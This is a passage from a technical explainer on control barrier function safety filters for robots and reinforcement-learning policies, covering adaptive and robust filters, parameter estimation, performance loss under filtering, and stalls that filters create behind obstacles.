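Flattening the barrier function away from the boundary avoids the worst of this. If the function were flat beyond 30 centimetres from the wall, for example, the robot could move freely until it came that close, and the strict condition and the updates would begin there. In a cruise-control simulation, a flattened barrier kept a car at the required distance even though the initial friction estimates were ten times too high.

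The flat top has its own drawback. A robot commanded to go forward crosses into the strict zone, the filter pushes it out, and it crosses again. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) show in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that this produces *chattering*, a rapid oscillation of the control.

### A margin from the largest possible error

Lopez and colleagues restore the missing term. They don't know the estimation error, but they can bound it, and putting the largest possible error e into the formula gives a value that C can never be below. The condition becomes

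(dh/dt according to the estimate) ≥ −α(h − e²/(2γ)).

For the robot, this is v ≤ θ̂ + α(p − e²/(2γ)). The error bound e is the full width of the parameter range, since the estimate may be at one end and the true value at the other. With γ = 1, the initial range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives e = 1 and a margin of 0.5 metres. Once data narrow the range to 0.1–0.3, e is 0.2 and the margin is 2 centimetres. The margin shrinks by a factor of 25 when the range shrinks by a factor of five, because the error is squared.

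With an estimate of 0.2 in the middle of the narrow range, the robot may approach at 1.18 m/s from 1 metre, compared with 1.1 m/s under the plain robust filter. But the update rule still lowers the estimate by 1 m/s every second, so after a tenth of a second the estimate reaches 0.1, the bottom of the range, and the limit at 1 metre falls to 1.08 m/s. With the wide range and an initial estimate of 0, the limit at 1 metre starts at 0.5 m/s and reaches zero half a second later. A higher adaptation gain shrinks the margin, but the estimate then falls to the bottom of the range sooner, and the limit approaches that of the plain robust filter. In this example, adaptation alone gains almost nothing over the worst case, and nearly all the benefit comes from the narrower range. Lopez and colleagues also prefer reducing the model error to raising the gain, because very fast adaptation has well-known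 side effects.

The proof guarantees that the robot won't hit the wall, but not that it will stay outside the margin. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall, the drift estimate is 0 and the true drift is −0.5 m/s. The filter allows no approach speed, but the drift pushes the robot to about 0.41 metres before the estimate has fallen far enough for the filter to drive it back. Lopez and colleagues state that the robot also stays outside the margin, but their argument bounds h using the actual estimation error, while the margin is based on the largest possible error.

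*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) separates the estimator from the filter for systems that act in discrete time steps. The filter works with any estimator that supplies a best guess, a set certain to contain the true value, and a limit on how much the guess can change between steps. An engineer can therefore use a standard method such as least squares, where the estimate follows the measurements and has no built-in tendency to become more pessimistic.

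### Ruling out values with set-membership identification

*Set-membership identification* narrows the range by discarding every parameter value that contradicts a measurement. Suppose the robot drives towards the wall at 0.5 m/s and its sensors show the distance shrinking at 0.3 m/s, so the drift appears to be 0.2 m/s. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1, the true drift must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A second drift estimate of 0.27, with the same possible error, would give a range of 0.17–0.37. Only drifts between 0.17 and 0.3 are consistent with both measurements.

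If the drift is constant and the error limit is correct, this procedure never discards the true value, and the range can only shrink. Lopez and colleagues prove that the filter remains safe as the range shrinks. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) extends the idea to systems in which the effect of the controls is also uncertain, such as a robot whose motors produce a force that isn't known exactly.

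Lopez and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic parameters, which set how strongly the air damps pitching and how strongly lift turns the nose. In the first half of an aerobatic turn, with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second, the filter with set-membership identification let the aircraft reach 97.9% of that limit. The robust adaptive filter without set-membership identification kept the aircraft further below the limit, about as far as the earlier adaptive filter with the flattened barrier did, but it avoided the earlier filter's chattering.

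How much the range shrinks depends on how the system moves. In the aerobatic turn, the bounds narrowed by 63.0% for the damping parameter and 90.5% for the lift parameter. When the aircraft followed a gentle oscillation of 20 degrees either way, they narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%. Damping acts in proportion to pitch rate, so slow pitching provides little data about it. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) formalizes the same dependence. Its parameter error falls to zero exponentially under *persistent excitation*, meaning motion varied enough to keep providing data about every parameter. A filter that restricts motion can therefore delay the measurements that would justify relaxing it.

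### When the drift changes

A range that can only shrink is a risk if θ isn't constant. Suppose the filter has settled on 0.1–0.3 m/s and the robot crosses onto a slope with a drift of −0.3 m/s. At 1 metre, the filter still allows 1.1 m/s, when the correct limit is 0.7 m/s. If the policy uses all the speed it is allowed, the robot reaches the wall while still moving toward it at 0.4 m/s. The range implied by the new measurements doesn't overlap the old one, so their intersection is empty, and the method has no rule for widening the range again.

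*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by discarding old data. Its filter has a bank of candidate models and scores each by how well it predicted the most recent measurements. It then enforces the barrier condition for every model whose error is within a tolerance of the lowest. For the robot, the bank could hold drifts from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. On the first slope, the filter might select 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and allow 1.1 m/s. Once the recent measurements all come from the second slope, it would select −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 and allow 0.6 m/s.

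The tolerance sets how conservative the filter is. At zero, the filter uses only the single best model. At a high enough value, it enforces the condition for the whole bank and becomes an ordinary robust filter. The safety guarantee requires at least one retained model to predict behavior no safer than the vehicle's real behavior. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that some tolerance achieves this if the bank contains such a model, but the controller can't calculate that tolerance, so they chose one by experiment.

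In their simulations, a quadrotor with an unknown payload flew through abrupt wind reversals. With their filter, it stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting point, as it did with a filter that was given the true dynamics. With the adaptive and robust filters used for comparison, it succeeded in 0–88% of runs. AL-Sunni and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie drone in wind and with a swinging payload that it suddenly released, and drove a model race car on surfaces with different grip. A longer window makes the filter less sensitive to noise but slower to react, because it relies on outdated data for longer.

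### Adapting the barrier gain instead

The phrase "adaptive CBF" has a second meaning. In *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) let the barrier gain change over time, rather than estimating unknown parameters, so that the filter's optimisation problem still has a solution when the actuators weaken.

The example is a 1,650-kilogram car moving at 20 m/s, initially 100 metres behind another travelling at about 14 m/s. The gap must never fall below 10 metres. While the filter is already braking, the tyres begin to slip and the strongest available braking falls steadily from 37% to 20% of gravity. With fixed gains, the filter soon requires more braking than the car can deliver, so the problem becomes infeasible. It stays feasible throughout the simulation when the gains are adjustable. The controller treats the rate of change of one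 gain as an extra control, keeps that gain from going negative, and steers it towards a small preferred value.

This kind of adaptation can also reduce conservativeness. Xiao and colleagues prove that when the gains may vary, any motion that stays strictly inside the safe set satisfies the barrier condition for some choice of gains. They add that the optimisation, which accounts only for the current moment, isn't guaranteed to find those gains. Varying the gains also doesn't increase the car's maximum braking.

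For the drifting robot, raising α from 1 to 2 would lift the robust limit at 1 metre from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. But the filter would still use an assumed drift of −0.5 m/s and block any commanded approach within 25 centimetres of the wall. The two kinds of adaptation address different causes of restriction, so a filter described only as "adaptive" may be unable to learn about a disturbance.

### Error bounds that depend on where the policy has been

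So far θ has been a single number. If the drift varies from place to place, the filter has to learn a function, commonly with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every state. The standard deviation is small near past measurements, and the prediction returns to the designer's initial assumption far from them.

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the disturbance lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean. Two standard deviations give about 95% confidence. If the model predicts a drift of 0.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s on a familiar stretch of floor, the filter covers drifts from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s and allows a speed of 1.1 m/s at 1 metre. On an unfamiliar stretch, the model may revert to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation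 of 0.25 m/s, so the filter covers −0.5 to 0.5 m/s and allows 0.5 m/s. A policy that takes a new route can lose more than half its speed even though the floor is the same. Each pass adds data, so the margin shrinks around the places the robot has visited.

*Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) compares three versions of such a filter on a simulated robot with left and right drive inputs. All three satisfied every safety constraint, but the robot reached its goals only with the version that used both the learned estimate and an adaptive error bound. One of the other versions was active the whole time, and the robot never followed its intended commands.

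However, a narrow error bound does not guarantee that a policy works well under the filter. Emam and colleagues trained policies with the filter in the loop on two simulated tasks. In one, a wheeled robot on a slope had to reach a goal among obstacles. In the other, a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane had to do the same while staying near a safety pilot. They then tested each policy, without retraining, in 200 new layouts with different obstacles.

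| How the policy was trained | Wheeled robot: layouts completed | Quadcopter: layouts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Filter in the loop, baseline learning method | 21% | 34% |
| Filter in the loop, corrections included in learning | 17% | 52% |
| As above, but future corrections ignored | 63% | 69% |

The policies trained without the filter performed best when it was applied. For the delivery robot, by contrast, training with the filter helped because the policy learned to take the detour and the same gap stayed blocked. Here the obstacles moved, and the policies trained with the filter had learned to avoid places that were now free. Emam and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to this effect, so the loss is a mismatch loss, and tightening the Gaussian process's bounds would not have removed it.

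Their remedy, in the last row, changes how the policy learns the value of its actions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Emam and colleagues use the corrected action, which the robot executed, for the immediate step, but estimate the later value as if no filter would intervene. The policy then learns the route to the goal without learning the positions of the training obstacles. The filter still protects the robot during training.

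Including the corrections in learning helped when the constraints stayed the same. In a simulated line of five cars, the filter could make the policy's car brake or accelerate sharply. To a policy that learned without information about these corrections, they looked like sudden changes in the car's dynamics, and in several trials the simplest version learned nothing useful. The methods that took the corrections into account learned much faster.

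### Measuring the disturbance directly

A *disturbance observer* needs no record of past visits. It predicts the next state from the known dynamics, compares the prediction with the measurement, and attributes the difference to the disturbance. Suppose the drifting robot commands 0.5 m/s and the observer starts with a drift estimate of zero. The observer predicts that the robot will be 5 millimetres closer after a hundredth of a second, but the sensors show that it is only 3 millimetres closer. Dividing the 2-millimetre difference by a hundredth of a second gives a drift of 0.2 m/s.

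*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) uses such an observer with an error bound that a designer can calculate in advance. Before the first update, the filter must assume the worst-case drift. Afterwards, for a constant drift of at most 0.5 m/s and an observer parameter of 1 per second, the paper's formula bounds the error at 0.005 m/s. Even on a floor it has never crossed, the robot may then approach at about 1.19 m/s from 1 metre, close to the 1.2 m/s that perfect knowledge of the drift would allow.

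The formula's error bound goes to zero as the observer updates more often, but the formula doesn't include sensor noise, whose effect grows as updates become more frequent. If the measured change in position is wrong by 1 millimetre, the drift estimate is wrong by 0.1 m/s with an update every hundredth of a second, and by 1 m/s with an update every thousandth. The designer has to add a margin for this error.

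Cheng and colleagues compared their observer-based filter with the Gaussian-process method from *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019). Both filters corrected the policy throughout training. A simulated wheeled robot on slippery ground learned its task within 60 episodes with the observer and needed at least 90 with the Gaussian process. It never violated a safety limit with the observer. With the Gaussian process, its violation rate was 12% over the first 50 episodes and zero over the last 50 of 200. The policy trained with the Gaussian process took a more cautious path and stopped just short of the target.

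The gap was much wider for a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path without leaving a circle of radius 0.85 metres. The policy converged in under 2,000 episodes with the observer, but most trials with the Gaussian process had not produced an equally good policy after 6,000. The table gives the rates of safety violations.

| Training episodes | Disturbance observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained policy |
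|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

These numbers don't show that Gaussian processes are always worse. Cheng and colleagues consider the baseline's error bound incorrect and say it can be too small when data are scarce. A correct bound would be wider early in training, which should mean fewer violations and a more restrictive filter. Scarce data therefore reduces either performance or safety, depending on whether the bound reflects the model's uncertainty. The observer's early violations have another cause. The researchers had not verified that their barrier was valid within the quadrotor's thrust limits, so the theoretical guarantee didn't apply.

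An observer estimates the disturbance only where the robot is now, and its estimate lags when the disturbance changes. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) puts an observer-based filter around a learned aircraft controller and bounds the remaining estimation error by the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the robot's drift could change by up to 0.1 m/s every second and the gain were 10 per second, the error would settle at 0.01 m/s or less. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) moves the estimation out of the filter. The filter checks commands for an idealised model, an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow that model, and the margin covers the difference between machine and model.

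### Starting deployment with a wide bound

An adaptive filter can create a mismatch between training and deployment because its limits change as it learns. Suppose the drifting robot's policy finishes training under a filter that has narrowed the drift to 0.1–0.3. If the deployed filter starts again with a range of −0.5 to 0.5, the policy proposes 1.1 m/s at 1 metre, but the filter allows only 0.5 m/s. The robot regains the lost speed once the filter has relearned the drift, but near a wall or in a corridor it may have to stop before then.

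Carrying data over from earlier runs shortens this period. *Neural Barriers* (2026) tests a filter on a physical robot that learns, while the robot moves, how the real dynamics differ from the model. The robot followed a visibly steadier path at the beginning when the filter started with more data from earlier runs. Even in those runs, which lasted 150 seconds, the learned correction began to match the measured one closely only after about 35 seconds.

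## The Safety Gymnasium car: when filtering costs no performance

A policy trained and deployed with the same filter faces no new limits in deployment, but it may still lose performance, depending on what the filter forbids. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. The paper disputes a common belief in the field that enforcing hard constraints during training limits what a policy can eventually achieve. Its experiments use a simulated car with learned approximations of a perfect filter.

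### Two versions of the same problem

Oh and colleagues start from an ordinary decision process, with states, actions, rewards and random transitions, and add a failure set. For a car, this contains the states in which it touches an obstacle. The *safety-critical decision process* looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to Pr[the state never enters the failure set] = 1.

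Unlike a cost budget, this constraint allows no crashes at all.

Let Ω be the maximal safe set. Because transitions are random, an action counts as safe in state s only if every next state it could lead to is in Ω. Call the set of these actions A_safe(s). A policy that starts in Ω and always picks from A_safe(s) never fails. Any other action might take the system out of Ω, where no policy can be certain of avoiding failure. The policies that meet the constraint from every state in Ω are therefore exactly those that only use actions in A_safe(s).

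In the *filtered decision process*, the policy may propose anything, and a perfect filter φ converts the proposed action a into the executed action φ(s, a). In every state in Ω, the filter meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

The policy receives the reward for the executed action and observes the resulting state. The learning algorithm therefore treats the filter as part of the environment, like friction. The conditions don't require the filter to choose the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so it may also switch to a fallback such as braking.

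### The theorem

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays fixed, and it needs some technical conditions that make the expected values well defined. It has three parts:

1. The system stays in Ω throughout training, however bad the policy's proposals are.
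2. Any learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

Part 1 follows from the filter's first condition. Part 2 holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process, so the existing convergence proofs apply as long as their requirements are met, such as the agent trying the relevant actions often enough.

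The adaptive filters in the previous section don't meet these assumptions, because their limits change as they collect data.

### Why the best value is the same

Suppose a car near a wall has three possible actions. Steering left would earn a total return of 6, and braking would earn 3. Driving straight on would earn 9 but would take the car out of Ω. The best safe choice is to steer left, for 6. The filter replaces driving straight on with braking, so the three proposals are worth 6, 3 and 3, and the best return is still 6.

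The general proof compares two equations. For a value function V, let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The best value in the safety-critical process satisfies

V(s) = max of Q(s, a) over the actions a in A_safe(s),

and the best value in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max of Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions a.

The first condition excludes unsafe actions from the second maximum. The second condition ensures that every safe action is included, because the policy can propose any of them and the filter will pass it unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, so the two equations are the same.

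This equation has only one solution. If two value functions differ by at most d, substituting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so the difference between two solutions cannot shrink and must be zero. The best values in the two processes are therefore equal.

The trained policy's proposals already went through φ in training. If the same φ runs at deployment, every executed action has the same probability as in training, and so do the states and rewards that follow. The policy earns the same return, and if it was within ε of the best in training, it still is. The restriction loss is therefore zero, and the mismatch loss is at most ε.

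### Where the proof breaks

If the filter protects only a smaller safe set, the second condition fails. Suppose the filter assumes a slippery floor and blocks the car from steering left. All three proposals now lead to braking, and the best value drops from 6 to 3. More training can't recover the difference. As long as the system can always remain in the smaller set, training is still safe and the convergence result still holds, but the algorithm converges to the best policy under that filter, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

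But the second condition is stronger than necessary. The best values match as long as the filter passes the actions of one best safe policy and keeps everything else safe. A filter that keeps a robot unnecessarily far from people does not reduce performance in an empty hall. The same filter can therefore have a restriction loss in one task and none in another.

If the deployed filter differs from the training filter, the last step fails, because the executed actions no longer have the probabilities they had in training. The theorem then gives no bound on the return, even if the new filter is more permissive. For example, a robot might scan shelf labels and read them best at 0.5 m/s. If its training filter limits it to 0.5 m/s, the policy can learn to propose 2 m/s, because the robot will still drive at 0.5 m/s. If an engineer later raises the limit to 1.5 m/s, which is still safe, the robot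 drives at 1.5 m/s and misses labels. Neither filter blocks the best speed, so the restriction loss is zero and the whole loss is a mismatch loss.

### How far a robust barrier is from perfect

In the braking example, even a barrier filter with the best constant gain and no disturbance margin blocked some safe speeds, which a perfect filter never does.

A robust barrier adds such a margin, and its assumed bound would have to equal the largest disturbance that can occur. If the bound is higher, the filter blocks some safe actions, which breaks the second condition, and if it is lower, the filter can let unsafe actions through, which breaks the first. Normally distributed disturbances have no maximum, so every state can have some tiny chance of leading to failure, and the maximal safe set may be empty.

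Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive filter available. In their follow-up, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), they aim for robust barriers that protect the largest possible set of states.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests exact and cautious barriers on a system simple enough for the best safe controller to be known. A point moves along a line between limits at −1 and 1, with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. Its reward rises as it approaches targets at −2 and 2, which lie outside the limits, so the best safe behaviour is to get as close to a limit as possible without crossing it. The exact barrier accounts for the acceleration limit, while the cautious one is simpler and treats the point as if it could set its velocity directly.

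| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the simpler barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through the simpler barrier, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact barrier barely reduced performance, as the theorem predicts. The simpler barrier with gain 0.5 reduced it by about 10%. The policy had trained under that barrier, so the loss is probably almost all restriction loss. With gain 3, the policy performed better only by crossing the limits, because such a high gain requires harder braking than the point can produce.

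### The car in simulation

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a public benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Its Car agent has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars in a walled square. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing a surrounding wall. The policy receives 72 sensor values in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid-based calculation of the maximal safe set.

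The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state and action is, together with a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter compares the network's safety estimate with a threshold and switches to the fallback if the estimate is too low.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It passes the proposal only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation.

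A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so the rollout-based filter is valid even if the learned fallback is poor. A poor fallback only makes the filter reject more actions. The value-based filter has no such guarantee, because its network can be wrong.

The filtered policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of its value together. One comparison policy used SAC without a filter, but each episode ended at the first violation. The other used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which maximises return while keeping expected cost within a set limit. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

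| Method | Goal: violations in training | Goal: final return | Circle: violations in training | Circle: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Level with SAC | None | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, fewer than SAC | Level with SAC | Some, fewer than CPO | Level with SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Second most | Level with both filters | Most | Level with value-based filter |
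| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very low |

With more training, CPO caught up with the others in Goal and with SAC and the value-based filter in Circle. It may have learned slowly partly because its network was smaller, with 64 neurons per layer compared with 256 for the SAC policies. CPO's cost budget permits some violations, so the best policy within the budget could in principle get a higher return than any policy that never fails. CPO's low returns therefore don't show that a hard constraint is better for performance than a budget.

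In Circle, the rollout-based filter outperformed plain SAC, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped the policy learn. The Circle reward encourages speed, which often sends an untrained car into the wall, so a filter that prevents those crashes leaves more of the training data for useful driving. The filter's lead can't come from a higher attainable return, because plain SAC could have learned the same safe driving.

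The experiment shows that approximate filters can avoid any measurable loss of performance, but its conditions were favourable. The circle lies inside the wall, and from many starting positions in Goal the shortest path avoids every obstacle, so even a somewhat cautious filter would rarely block the best action. The rollout-based filter predicted the car's motion with the simulator, so it needed no margin for model error. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so they partly selected it for low performance loss. The walls and pillars also stayed in place, whereas Emam and colleagues' filter-trained policies, which did badly, faced new obstacle layouts.

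The violation counts also leave out the training needed to make the filter. Training the fallback took 2 million steps, 13–20 times as many as training a driving policy. But the same filter can work for many tasks, as long as the car's dynamics and the failure set don't change.

Oh and colleagues didn't test a policy trained without the filter and then deployed with it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with their own learned filter, which they say only approximates a perfect one. On a similar car-and-circle task, the average return was 19.20 when the policy trained through the filter and 8.96 when it didn't. The mismatch between training and deployment doesn't account for the whole difference, because the filter learned alongside the policy, and a policy that proposes more unsafe actions may give the filter worse training data.

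### The nearest safe action may not be the best one

The theorem shows that a good policy exists in the filtered process, but not how easily an algorithm finds it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that learning can go wrong if the algorithm ignores the filter's correction.

Suppose a robot chooses a forward speed u₁ and a sideways speed u₂, and the value of each choice is

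Q(u₁, u₂) = 10 − 2(u₁ − 2)² − 2(u₁ − 2)u₂ − u₂².

The best unrestricted action is (2, 0), worth 10, but the filter limits forward speed to 1. The nearest allowed action is (1, 0), worth 8. The best allowed action is (1, 1), worth 9, because a robot that can't drive straight ahead at full speed gains by also moving sideways. An algorithm that finds the best unrestricted action and then projects it onto the allowed set chooses (1, 0), losing a point with no gain in safety. Gros and colleagues propose searching for the highest Q among only the safe actions.

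This error wouldn't arise in Oh and colleagues' filtered process if the learned values were accurate. The algorithm learns the value of each proposal after correction, so it would assign 8 to proposing (2, 0) and 9 to proposing (1, 1).

Many algorithms instead improve the policy in small steps along the gradient of the return, and ignoring the filter can make them step in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy proposes (2 + t, −t), where t is its only adjustable number and starts at 0. The executed action is (1, 0), where value would rise at a rate of 4 with forward speed and 2 with sideways speed. Raising t increases the proposed forward speed and decreases the sideways speed, so an algorithm that ignores the filter calculates a gradient of 4 − 2 = 2 and raises t. But the filter blocks any increase in forward speed, so the true gradient is 0 − 2 = −2 and the algorithm should lower t. If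 it does, it reaches (1, 1) at t = −1.

For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues correct the gradient with a matrix that removes the blocked directions. For stochastic policies, the algorithm has to use the probability of the proposed action together with the value of the executed action. Either correction makes the gradient estimate unbiased. They do not measure how much the bias reduces return without correction.

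### Many proposals, one executed action

An unbiased gradient can still lack information. In the pillar example, the policy proposed (1.0, 0.5) and the filter executed (0.7, 0.1). The filter would have executed the same action if the policy had proposed (1.3, 0.9). Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that one was much further from safe than the other. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Filters that switch to a fallback have an extreme form of it, because they replace every refused proposal in a given state with the same action.

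Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put a projection filter during training. If the filter is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' work, the algorithm learns a value for each proposed action. Proposals that the filter maps to the same action have equal values, so the value function is flat in the direction that would lead back to the safe set. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm learns values only for executed actions and calculates the gradient through the filter. The filter's derivative is zero in that direction, so the gradient is too. At a corner where several constraints meet, the gradient can be zero in every direction, and the policy stops improving.

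The best achievable return is provably the same for both placements if the safe actions in each state form a convex set. This holds even if the filter is imperfect, because the proof compares the placements with each other and not with the best safe policy. For some algorithms that choose actions at random, including A2C, even the individual training updates are identical. The placements produced different results for policies that always give the same action in the same state. The table gives average returns with the TD3 algorithm.

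| Task | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 |

Putting the filter in the environment worked better in three of the four tasks. Markgraf and colleagues explain that the value function is completely flat only if the algorithm has learned it perfectly, so errors in the estimate can leave some slope for the policy to follow. The zero derivative inside the policy is always there because it comes from the filter itself. With a penalty on corrections, putting the filter in the policy worked at least as well as putting it in the environment, but training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long.

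Placing the filter in the environment doesn't always solve the problem either. On the pendulum, A2C trained this way learned a policy that needed about 170 corrections per run and scored −177. Adding a penalty on the distance between proposed and executed actions raised the score to about −7 under the same filter. The first policy therefore had a mismatch loss of at least 170, even though it trained and ran with the same filter.

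## A robot stopped behind an obstacle: stalls created by the filter

A filter that blocks only unsafe actions can still prevent a robot from completing its task. The usual barrier filter replaces a blocked action with the nearest allowed one, which is sometimes to stand still.

A robot sets its velocity directly and has its goal at the origin, (0, 0). Its policy proposes the velocity −x, where x is the robot's position in metres. This velocity points straight at the goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer. The robot starts at (4, 0), and a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands at (2, 0), directly between the robot and the goal.

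At (3, 0) the robot touches the pillar. The policy proposes (−3, 0), but the clearance h is zero, so the barrier condition allows no movement towards the pillar. The filter adds a correction of (3, 0), directly away from the pillar, and the executed action is (0, 0). The filter would also allow the robot to move sideways at (0, 1), or 1 m/s, which would start it on a route round the pillar. But this differs from the proposal by √10, or about 3.16, while standing still differs by only 3. The robot is then stuck, like the delivery robot at the blocked gap.

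The filter adds no excess margin here, because every velocity it blocks at (3, 0) would take the robot into the pillar. A perfect filter that chose the nearest safe action would stop the robot in the same place. Another policy could drive round the pillar under the same filter, so the whole loss would be a mismatch loss.

### Where the filter can stop a robot

An *equilibrium* is a state in which a system stays put. The goal is an equilibrium, and any other equilibrium that the filter adds is an *undesired equilibrium*, or stall. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that this kind of filter creates stalls only on the boundary of the safe set. The filter never corrects more than it has to, so whenever it is active, dh/dt is exactly −αh. A robot at rest has dh/dt = 0, so if the filter is active, h must be zero, which means the robot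 is on the boundary.

For a robot that sets its velocity directly, a boundary point is a stall if the proposed velocity there points into the obstacle at right angles to its surface. The barrier gain α doesn't appear in this condition, so changing it only changes how fast the robot arrives at the stall. Choosing another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove the stall either, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) show in *Equilibria and Their Stability Do Not Depend on the Control Barrier Function*. Adding a margin for disturbances only moves the stall outwards. With α = 1 per second and an assumed disturbance of 0.2 m/s, the robot stops at (3.2, 0).

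### When a small push is enough

The stall at (3, 0) is easy to escape. Let θ be the robot's angle around the pillar, measured from the far side, so that its position on the edge is (2 + cos θ, sin θ). The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the pillar and leaves the part along the edge, which gives

dθ/dt = 2 sin θ.

At θ = 0 the robot doesn't move, but any small angle grows. A robot that starts 1° off the axis (less than 2 centimetres to one side) takes about 2.6 seconds to slide round to 120°. There the proposal no longer points into the pillar, and the robot drives straight to the goal. Sensor noise or an uneven floor would probably move a real robot off the axis.

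A stall of this kind is a *saddle point*, which the robot approaches along one line and moves away from in other directions. Every continuous policy has some starting points from which the robot never reaches the goal, because the policy has to send the robot left of the obstacle from some points and right from others, with a dividing line in between. For one connected obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that, except in borderline cases, the number of stalls is odd and there is one more saddle point than there are stable stalls, so the best possible result is a single saddle point.

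A stable stall is much worse, because the robot returns to it after a small push. Suppose the policy proposes (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂), with separate gains along and across the axis. A small angle from the axis now grows at the rate 3k₁ − k₂, so the stall is stable if k₂ is more than three times k₁. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 4, the policy steers the robot back to the axis faster than the pillar's curve deflects it. A robot that touches the pillar within 48° of the axis, or about 75 centimetres to either side, slides back to (3, 0) and stays there.

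For a pillar of radius r at distance D from the goal, the stall is stable if k₂/k₁ exceeds 1 + D/r. A safety margin has the same effect as a wider pillar. It lowers this threshold, so it can turn a harmless stall into a permanent one. The table uses k₁ = 1.

| Sideways gain k₂ | Margin | Growth rate of a small angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | +2.0 per second | Slides round |
| 2.8 | None | +0.2 per second | Slides round slowly |
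| 2.8 | 20 cm | −0.13 per second | Stays behind the pillar |
| 4 | None | −1.0 per second | Stays behind the pillar |

The second and third rows have the same policy. The 20-centimetre margin lengthens the shortest route from (4, 0) to the goal by 5%, from 4.51 to 4.74 metres. For a policy that steers around the obstacle, the margin adds only this distance, but under this policy the robot never reaches the goal if it meets the margin within about 45 centimetres of the axis. A designer who tested the policy without the margin would have seen the robot reach the goal after a small push.

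### Stalls caused by shape

The robot can stall even when the gains are equal. If the obstacle has a dent on the side away from the goal, the policy −x drives the robot into the dent and holds it there. Mestres and colleagues calculate such a stall for a peanut-shaped obstacle.

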